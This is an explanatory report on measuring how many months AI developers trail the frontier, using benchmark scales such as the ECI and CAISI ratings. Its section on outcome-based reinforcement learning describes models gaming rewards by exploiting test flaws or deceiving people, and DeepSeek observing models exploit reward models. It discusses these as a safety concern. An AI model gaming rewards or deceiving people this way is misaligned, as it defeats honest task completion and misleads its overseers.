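# Months behind the frontier: measuring an AI developer's lag, and the lag from forgoing outcome-based reinforcement learning

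## What does it mean to be months behind the frontier?

Independent evaluators often express how far a developer's AI models trail the leaders' as a length of time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculated in May 2026 that the best freely downloadable models had trailed the best proprietary ones by four months on average since January. This means the downloadable models did about as well on tests as the best models from four months earlier.

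Evaluators call these tests benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model solves. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and compared it with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which involves translating software tools from one programming language into another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. On problems from a mathematics contest, they scored 99% and 96%. The gap is 34 points on the first test and 3 on the second, and neither number is much use to someone who doesn't know the tests. CAISI concluded overall that V4 Pro lags the frontier by about 8 months, which is at least in a unit everyone understands.

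V4 Pro is an open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, then run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how this distinction gives the number of months a practical meaning. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can strip out its safeguards. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by some months, defenders of computer networks have about that long to prepare, with the help of the best closed models, before the same ability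 circulates without controls.

### The lag as an equation

The frontier on a given date is the best score that any released model has reached by that date. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so a lag behind the released frontier may understate how far a developer is behind the best unreleased models.

Write F(t) for the frontier at date t. Because it records the best score so far, F can rise or stay flat but cannot fall. Write c(t) for the best score of the trailing developer on the same date. The score gap is the vertical distance between the two curves, F(t) − c(t). The lag, L, is the horizontal distance: how far back along the frontier one has to go to find the level at which the trailing developer stands now. It is the L that satisfies

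F(t − L) = c(t).

An invented example shows how differently the two distances can behave. Suppose that the frontier passes through these four scores:

| Date | Frontier score |
|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 100 |
| January, year 2 | 106 |
| October, year 2 | 124 |
| January, year 3 | 130 |

A trailing developer is 6 points below the frontier in both January of year 2 and January of year 3. In January of year 2 it scores 100, which was the frontier's score a year earlier, so its lag is 12 months. In January of year 3 it scores 124, which the frontier reached the previous October, so its lag is 3 months. The lag shrank by three quarters even though the score gap stayed the same, because the frontier gained 6 points in year 1 and 24 in year 2.

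Where the frontier climbs at a steady r points per month, the relation reduces to a division:

L = (F(t) − c(t)) / r.

In the example, the lag is 6 / 0.5 = 12 months at first and 6 / 2 = 3 months later. If the developer had instead stayed exactly 12 months behind, it would have scored 106 in January of year 3, and its score gap would have grown from 6 points to 24. A developer can therefore stay in the same position on one measure while gaining or losing a lot on the other, so "catching up" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

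In practice, the frontier jumps when a better model comes out and stays flat until the next one. There is often no past date on which it had exactly the laggard's score, so the evaluator needs a convention. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a simple one, defining the lag as D − T, where D is the release date of the open-weight model and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had reached at least the same score. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a composite index of hard benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so that was GLM-5.2's lag behind the closed frontier. The best closed model on the same index, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind.

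All of these lags are backward-looking, because they measure how long ago the frontier reached the lagging developer's present level. The forward-looking lag, the time the developer will need to reach today's frontier, may be longer or shorter.

### One problem, two kinds of training

A developer can fall behind because it has less computing power, fewer researchers or worse data. It can also fall behind because it chooses not to use a training method its competitors rely on. Here, that method is outcome-based reinforcement learning (outcome-based RL), and the main alternative is imitation. A small mathematics problem shows the difference: how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?

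In imitative training, a person first writes out a solution, such as "There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100 and 19 multiples of 5. Both counts include the 6 multiples of 15, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46." Software then runs the model through this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the weights to make the token the person wrote more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave the "6" after the minus sign a probability of 20%, the penalty is 1.61; at 60%, it would be 0.51. Developers apply this procedure first to an enormous body of web pages and books (pretraining), then to a much smaller set of chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning). Nobody checks any answer the model itself produces during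 this training. If the person had forgotten the double counting and written 52, training would have made 52 more probable in the same way.

Outcome-based RL begins with the model's own attempts. DeepSeek set out one version in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produces 16 attempts, which differ because its choice of tokens is partly random, and it puts each final answer in a marked box. A simple rule compares the contents of the box with the known answer, 46. Say that a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The software then grades each attempt against its group:

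advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.58. The software raises the probability of the tokens in correct attempts and lowers it for those in incorrect ones, in proportion to these numbers. It also limits the size of each change and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with 10,400 such steps, each using 32 questions. For programming problems, a set of test cases replaces the box.

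Nobody has shown the model how to count. An attempt that lists all 46 numbers one by one earns the same reward as one that subtracts the overlap, and so does an attempt in which two mistakes happen to cancel out. DeepSeek left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers and went back over its own steps more often. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the formula gives the model nothing to learn from. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before RL can help, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits pretraining with supplying the plausible attempts from which RL selects. So the practical choice is between imitation alone and imitation followed by RL.

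Reinforcement learning (RL) can also use rewards that do not come from checking a result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the "reward model") learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes RL with verifiable rewards as the same loop with a verification function in place of the reward model. A developer that wanted to give up outcome-based RL could therefore keep the algorithm and restrict only which rewards it uses.

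### Why anyone would give it up

The worry about outcome-based RL is that it strengthens whatever produced the reward. If a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it, or gets a good result by deceiving someone, training makes that behaviour more likely. Imitation does not reward such shortcuts, because it moves the model towards what the demonstrator wrote. A model that imitates decent people well enough ought to behave decently.

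That last idea is an old one in the field. It appears in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) and again in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), where the safety benefit of imitation is that the model tries only to produce outputs of safe humans. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they think six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would put humanity at risk of extinction are wrong. Sceptics reply that imitative training is still an opaque process of adjusting billions of weights, and that imitating the training text well does not show what is going on inside the model. The theory also assumes that the humans being imitated are safe, but pretraining text comes from everyone who writes on the internet, few of whom would pass as carefully chosen demonstrators.

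*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* states that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. It calls imitation "unlikely to be competitive" in the longer term, but suggests that it might still serve as a stepping stone by supplying research assistants for further safety work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise states that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it imitates. Where this limit lies for a present-day language model is not obvious, because the model imitates millions of people, none of whom knows everything it has read. The size of the handicap therefore has to be measured, and months of lag are one way to express it.

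### Three versions of forgoing outcome-based RL

"No outcome-based RL" can describe rather different developers. We need to distinguish three versions, because they differ in how much capability the developer gives up and in the safety argument.

- Version (a): no reward-based training at all. The developer uses pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and stops there.
- Version (b): the developer may also train on human preferences, as in RLHF, but gives no rewards for checked outcomes.
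- Version (c): as in version (b), and the developer may also train its model to imitate the outputs of other developers' RL-trained models. The general name for training one model on another's outputs is distillation.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post written after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, expresses the hope that laboratories would choose something close to version (b). They would keep to "pure language modeling", with RLHF and similar techniques acceptable provided that they do not dramatically enhance capabilities. That condition matters because concern about models gaming their rewards would not, by itself, be a good reason to choose version (b). DeepSeek's researchers refused to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training, and they used simple rules instead. In the last RL stage of R1, which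 ran for 1,700 steps, they used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because more of them might lead to this kind of gaming. Version (b) thus bans a kind of reward that DeepSeek found harder to exploit than the kind it keeps. The better argument for version (b) is that preference training adds less capability, so less can go wrong.

Version (c) weakens the safety argument at a different point. A developer that distils from an RL-trained model runs no outcome-based RL of its own, but its model imitates a system shaped by outcome-based RL instead of imitating people. That includes imitating whatever shortcuts the system picked up.

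The boundaries between the versions are somewhat unclear. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and its researchers found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer that collects text from today's web is probably doing a little of version (c) unintentionally. Rejection sampling, one stage of R1's training, is also hard to classify. A model makes many attempts, the developer discards the bad ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. The last step is ordinary imitation, but if the developer selects attempts by checking their results, a strict reading of all three versions rules the method out because outcomes determine what the model imitates.

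### Why open-weight models are the reference case

Developers of types (a), (b) and (c) are hypothetical, so they have no test scores. The trailing group whose lag evaluators have repeatedly published is open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists comparisons with the closed frontier from February and October 2025 and from May, September and October 2026. CAISI and AISI have made their own estimates with different tests. Open-weight models suit this work because each has a public release date and evaluators can run it on hardware they choose, as CAISI did with V4 Pro on rented cloud processors.

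They show how to measure a lag, but they are a poor stand-in for a developer that forgoes outcome-based RL. R1, for example, is an open-weight model whose reasoning ability came from outcome-based RL. Open-weight developers also constantly distill the strongest closed models, and Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks it likely that this explains a large part of their ability to keep pace. Their lag therefore reflects the use of both outcome-based RL and distillation, while version (a) allows neither.

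## How are scores on many benchmarks combined into one capability scale?

To calculate a lag, an evaluator has to place today's trailing model on the same scale as frontier models from months or years earlier. No single benchmark can do this for long, because each one separates only models within a limited range of ability, and frontier models soon exceed that range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both do extremely well on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense.

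Evaluators also don't run every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings. Averaging each model's available scores would favour models tested only on easy benchmarks. Designers of school exams have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and they often solve it with item response theory (IRT).

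### Item response theory

IRT estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who solved what. CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model, in which the probability that an AI model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the AI model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and the function σ converts the difference θ − δ into a probability of success. The AI model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 12% when it is two units below. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every task.

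The evaluator doesn't know the abilities or difficulties in advance, and estimates them from a grid with a row for each AI model, a column for each task and a mark for each success or failure. Software adjusts all the abilities and difficulties at once until the predicted probabilities match the marks as closely as possible. The method still works when some cells are empty, provided that enough AI models have tried some of the same tasks.

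An invented example shows how those shared results link old tests to new ones. Suppose that all the tasks within a test are equally difficult, and that three AI models have these scores:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (oldest) | 50% | – |
| Model B | 90% | 20% |
| Model C (newest) | – | 70% |

The logarithm of the odds of solving a question equals the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. On the old test it is 0 for A and 2.2 for B, so B is 2.2 units more able than A. On the new test it is −1.4 for B and 0.8 for C, so C is another 2.2 units above B. C is therefore about 4.4 units more able than A, although they have no test in common. The new test is 3.6 units harder than the old one. We can use the same formula to estimate the missing scores. A would solve about 3% of the new test, and C about 99% of the old one.

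This comparison depends on B. If B had been trained on some of the new test's questions, its score there would be too high, which would make the new test look too easy and the estimated distance from A to C too small. When dozens of AI models link the tests, one odd result distorts the estimate less.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks in its May 2026 evaluation. It reports ability in the style of Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict the odds of one player beating another, but with a task as the opponent. Each 400-point increase in a model's rating multiplies its odds of solving a task by 10, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

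In the May evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1260 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is 460 points, so the ratio of their odds is

10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for each of the two scores. If those errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points and the ratio is between 11 and 18. Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro are 199 points apart, which gives a ratio of about 3.

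How much difference this makes to success rates depends on the task. Take three tasks on which V4 Pro would succeed 10%, 50% and 95% of the time:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 10% | 26% | 61% |
| Medium task | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Easy task | 95% | 98% | 99.6% |

The same 460 points correspond to 51 percentage points on the hard task and fewer than 5 on the easy one. This is much of the reason V4 Pro could trail by 34 percentage points on PortBench and by only 3 on a mathematics contest.

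The odds ratio of 14 applies to each task, but the ratio between average scores on a whole benchmark is smaller. If a benchmark consisted of the three tasks above, V4 Pro would average 52% and GPT-5.5 85%, which gives an odds ratio of about 5. On CAISI's set of hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 71%, which also gives a ratio of about 5. Someone checking CAISI's scale against its published percentages could mistake this difference for an error.

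The ratings also depend on how the benchmarks are weighted and which ones are included. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Three of the nine benchmarks in the published table are mathematics contests, where V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5. Counting every benchmark equally would have given mathematics a third of the total weight instead of a fifth, and V4 Pro would have looked better. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 lists no test of abstract reasoning, so a rating from July is not strictly comparable with one from May.

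CAISI also limits how much work each AI model may do. A model working as an agent runs commands, reads the results and tries again, so it will often solve more tasks if it can run for longer. Without a limit, the scale would reflect how much work each model did as well as its ability. CAISI sets the limit in "weighted tokens". Every token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23%, and all the tokens it reads, including repeats, count another 2%. Total input is large because an agent rereads its growing record of the task at each step. An attempt with 600,000 tokens of output, 400,000 of new input and 5 million of total input would use 792,000 weighted tokens. The limit is 1 million for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. All the models also use the same agent software.

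### The Epoch Capabilities Index

CAISI's method requires the result of every individual task. Many developers and leaderboards publish only a total for each benchmark, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with totals. Ho and colleagues set out the formula behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of AI model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The new term, the slope α_b, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can solve one task can soon solve most of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow slope, for the same reason that a ratio of 14 shrank to 5 above.

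Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the difference with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
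| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A gain of 10 percentage points near the middle of WeirdML's score range thus corresponds to about 5 ECI points, while the same gain on ARC-AGI corresponds to about 2. ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability better, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of capability.

To estimate the three sets of numbers, Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusted them all to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The researchers dropped any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, so each remaining model links at least four benchmarks in the way model B did above. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute. This is an advantage for measuring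 lags because the frontier's rise over time is estimated from the scores rather than assumed.

The fit determines only relative positions. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. An ECI score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, though, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

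That claim depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line fit about as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. There is therefore little reason in the data to prefer either shape. The choice hardly matters in the middle of a benchmark's range, but near the ends the same score implies quite different amounts of capability under the two shapes.

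Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fitting method, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best one. Epoch AI reports the average of the plausible capability values as a model's ECI, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the method's assumptions. The method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The two anchor models are fixed at 130 and 150, so they have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

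### Why a model's score changes after its release

A model's ECI can change even if nobody tests it again. Epoch AI refits all the estimates together whenever it adds results, so a new model's score on an old benchmark can change that benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the estimated capability of every other model that took the test. The newest benchmarks are the most likely to cause such revisions. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these tests, because few models have scored well on them yet.

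The shifts can be small. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table and 147.1 in its later analysis of the frontier. The interval around o3's score changed much more, narrowing from 144.2–154.3 to 145.3–148.5, probably in part because the anchors no longer have any uncertainty of their own. The score for GPT-5 mini at medium effort moved further than o3's, from 142.0 in an earlier edition to 145.6 in the May table. Some of that rise may be because the May table gives every effort setting of a model the same value.

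A difference of 3.6 points is nearly half the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in the first months of 2026, which was 8 points. A careful evaluator takes both models' scores from the same edition, because comparing a new model's current ECI with an older model's ECI recorded last year can create or remove much of a gap.

### A weighted average and a time horizon

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's results on a chosen set of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates it without statistical fitting. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a model's score doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model. But an average makes sense only if all the models are tested on the same benchmarks. When the company replaces old benchmarks with harder ones, it has to start a new version of the index,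 and scores from different versions are not comparable.

For models of about the same date that have been tested on the same benchmarks, a weighted average and IRT can give nearly the same results. Averaging the percentages in CAISI's table, with equal weight for each of the five domains, gives GPT-5.5 83%, Opus 4.6 71% and V4 Pro 63%. This puts Opus 4.6 38% of the way from V4 Pro to GPT-5.5, compared with 43% on CAISI's fitted scale. When every model has a score on every benchmark, the one-parameter formula always ranks models in the order of their weighted totals. The choice of weights makes more difference here, since counting all nine benchmarks equally would narrow the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro from 20 percentage points to 14.

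The methods differ more when scores are near the top of a test. In an average, going from 96% to 99% counts as much as going from 44% to 47%, but the first step quadruples the odds of a correct answer and the second raises them by 13%. An average also can't link a 2023 model to a 2026 model unless somebody runs both on the same benchmarks.

METR, a research organisation that studies how well AI systems work on their own, uses a scale based on human working time. It measures how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. Success rates fall as the tasks get longer. If a model succeeds on 90% of five-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 10% of twelve-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is one hour. This resembles IRT, except that human working time determines a task's difficulty, so the difficulty doesn't depend on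 which AI models have attempted it.

A time horizon is easier to picture than 150 ECI points, but it is expensive to measure, since people have to do the tasks first, and it covers a narrower range of work. Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could stand in for it. They used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest to check it. The relationship was strong, with an R² of 0.85 (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, the median was 0.62. Their formula is

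horizon = e^(3.69 C − 4.58).

Converted to time, the scale gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours. A linear rise in capability corresponds to a horizon that keeps doubling. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

### Does one number fit?

All of these scales reduce an AI model to a single number, but models have uneven strengths. In CAISI's table, Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above V4 Pro, and under the one-parameter formula the higher-rated model has the better chance on every task. Yet V4 Pro did better on all three mathematics contests and slightly better on FrontierScience, a set of science problems. It was far behind on hacking (32% against 46%), PortBench (44% against 60%) and abstract puzzles (46% against 63%). A single ability rating cannot reproduce that pattern, though the smaller differences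 could be due to chance.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity, to see whether the simplest version would give informative results. The average R² between the scores their formula predicts and the actual scores is 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The single number therefore accounts for most of the variation, but some of the remaining variation is systematic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified. On GeoBench, where a model has to work out where a picture comes from, Google's Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower.

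Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the leftover pattern with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that does the same for the remaining variation. The first sum captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as would be expected of a general ability. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they did well on agentic tasks but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness". All further sums looked like noise.

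Half of the variation is less than one would expect from the R² figures, but the two analyses use different methods and benchmarks. The component analysis also requires a score for every model on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the most similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

Correlations between benchmarks also support a general factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. But many of these comparisons cover several years of progress. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at practically everything, so scores would correlate highly even if the underlying skills were unrelated. The correlation among models released within a few months of each other is more relevant to measuring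 a lag of a few months, and it could be much lower.

One response is to publish separate scales. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics or software results alone. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The domain scores show which models are unusually strong or weak in a domain, but Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace, so they cannot show whether mathematics has advanced faster than software. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to measure cyber ability, because the general index contained almost no cyber benchmarks. CAISI also fits a separate cyber scale, on which GLM-5.2 trails the frontier by less than it does overall.

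Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one number works as well as it does. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it gets better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's heavy investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training material, including RL environments for particular industries, is probably stronger evidence, although they might buy this material even if RL in one field helped in others.

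If a developer gave up outcome-based RL in the deep world, its score on a general scale would still be a fair guide to its performance on most tasks. In the contingent world, it might come close to the frontier on tests of knowledge but fall far behind in mathematics and programming, where checked answers are easiest to use as rewards. Its score would then depend heavily on how many benchmarks of each kind the evaluator had included. A single number fits existing benchmark results well, but this is weak evidence that it would describe such a developer, because those results come mostly from developers who have tried to improve all of these skills at once.

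## How is a gap in scores turned into a number of months?

Once every model has a score on one scale, an evaluator can look up when the frontier reached the trailing model's score. The evaluator needs a rule for scores that the frontier skipped, a way to decide when two scores are too close to tell apart, and a way to average over many models. These choices can change the estimated lag by several months on the same data.

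### One model under several rules

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI's table of May 2026 gives it an ECI score of 151.60. In the same edition, these closed models set successive records:

| Release date | Closed record-holder | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 |
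| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 |

On 17 November 2025 the frontier was 150.21, which Kimi K2.6 beats. The next day Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.45. *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts lag from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. For Kimi K2.6 that model is Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag is 5.0 months. Counting instead from the release of the last record-holder that Kimi K2.6 beats, which is GPT-5 Pro on 7 October, gives 6.4 months.

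The 5.0-month figure fits the definition of lag as the distance back to the frontier curve. The 6.4-month figure is the age of the model that Kimi K2.6 has just overtaken, which is often what people mean when they say a new model performs like an older one. Some closed developer presumably had a model scoring about 151.6 in its laboratory between those two dates. A straight line between the two records reaches 151.60 on 25 October, which would make the lag 5.8 months.

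Even a model's release date can be disputed. Epoch AI's table lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. Any lag behind o3 is almost four months longer if we count from the earlier date. The frontier here consists of released models, so the later date is the right one, but someone interested in what the leading laboratories could do at the time would use the earlier date.

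### Averaging over levels and averaging over days

The lag for one model depends heavily on where that model falls between two jumps, so evaluators usually average several lags. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged over levels of capability. On a chart of ECI scores against time, the best closed models form one staircase and the best open-weight models form a second to its right. Epoch AI measured the horizontal distance between the two at each height and took the average.

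For example, DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.86 in the May 2026 edition. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed 136 on 12 September 2024, so the distance at that score is 4.3 months. No closed model passed 139 until o1 on 17 December, so the distance at that score is 1.1 months. The average includes both distances, each weighted by the range of scores over which it applies.

From January 2023 to October 2025, the average horizontal distance was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI calculated the score gap in the same way, using a vertical line at each date, and got 7 points with an interval of 0 to 14.

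The horizontal average can understate the lag because it only covers scores that both groups have reached. In October 2025 the best open-weight model with an ECI score was an updated R1 from May 2025, at 139.6, while GPT-5 scored 150. Much of that 10-point stretch therefore added nothing to the 3.5 months, although all of it counted towards the 7 points. Epoch AI also warned that the gap might be overstated, because it had too few results to score some newer open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which it expected to beat R1. The May edition showed that the warning was sound, though not for gpt-oss-120b, which scored slightly below R1, but for a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released in July 2025, which scored 3.6 points above it.

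In May 2026, Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the top-scoring model at that time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

An average over days includes the growth in lag between releases, which a release-day figure leaves out. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 scored 148.22, just below GPT-5. Going by the scores alone, its lag was 5.7 months when it came out on 27 January. Because the model stayed the same, the lag then grew by a day every day and had reached 8.4 months by 19 April. The release of Kimi K2.6 the next day cut the lag to 5.0 months, but it had grown to 6.3 months by 28 May.

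*How far behind is open-source AI?* records only the low points of this pattern. It includes an open-weight model only if that model beat all earlier ones (23 of the 324 models tracked did), and it measures the lag on the day of release. By that measure, a developer that released one good model a year could look as close to the frontier as one that released a good model every month. The daily average is the better figure for someone who wants to know what is available on an ordinary day.

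### How close counts as caught up?

The models in these comparisons often differ by less than the error in their scores. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 on the ECI, 0.06 points below GPT-5, so its lag under the first-to-reach rule was 8.0 months. Nobody can measure an AI model's general capability to a tenth of an ECI point, but a score that much higher would have put GLM-5.1 above GPT-5. The count would then have started from GPT-5 Pro, and the lag would have been 6.0 months.

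Epoch AI deals with this by counting a statistical tie as catching up. In its October analysis, it treated DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. It also rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 128, on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 and came out 33 days earlier. DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher than Sonnet, came out six months after it. At that level, counting ties can shorten the measured lag from six months to about one.

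The May analysis uses a more explicit version based on the bootstrap, a way of estimating how much a result depends on which data happened to be available:

1. Draw benchmark scores at random from the full set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some scores appear several times in the new set and others not at all.
2. Refit the whole index to the new set. Every AI model gets a slightly different ECI score.
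3. Compare the open-weight model's new score with each past record-holder's new score from the same refit.
4. Repeat with many new sets. If the open-weight model comes out ahead of a record-holder in at least 5% of them, count it as having caught up.
5. Find the latest date on which a record-holder it had caught up with was still the leader. The lag is the time since then.

Comparing the two models within the same refit matters because much of the error seems to be shared. The published interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 3.2 points below its score to 7.7 above, and the one for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 3.6 below to 8.1 above. If a refit that raises one model's score usually raises the other's, Kimi K2.6 could score lower than GPT-5.5 Pro in nearly every refit even though their intervals overlap.

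The tie rule makes a large difference to Kimi K2.6's lag. If Kimi K2.6 wins 5% of comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro, the count starts on 11 December, when Gemini 3 Pro lost the lead, and the release-day lag falls from 5.0 to 4.3 months. If it also ties with GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag falls to 2.4 months.

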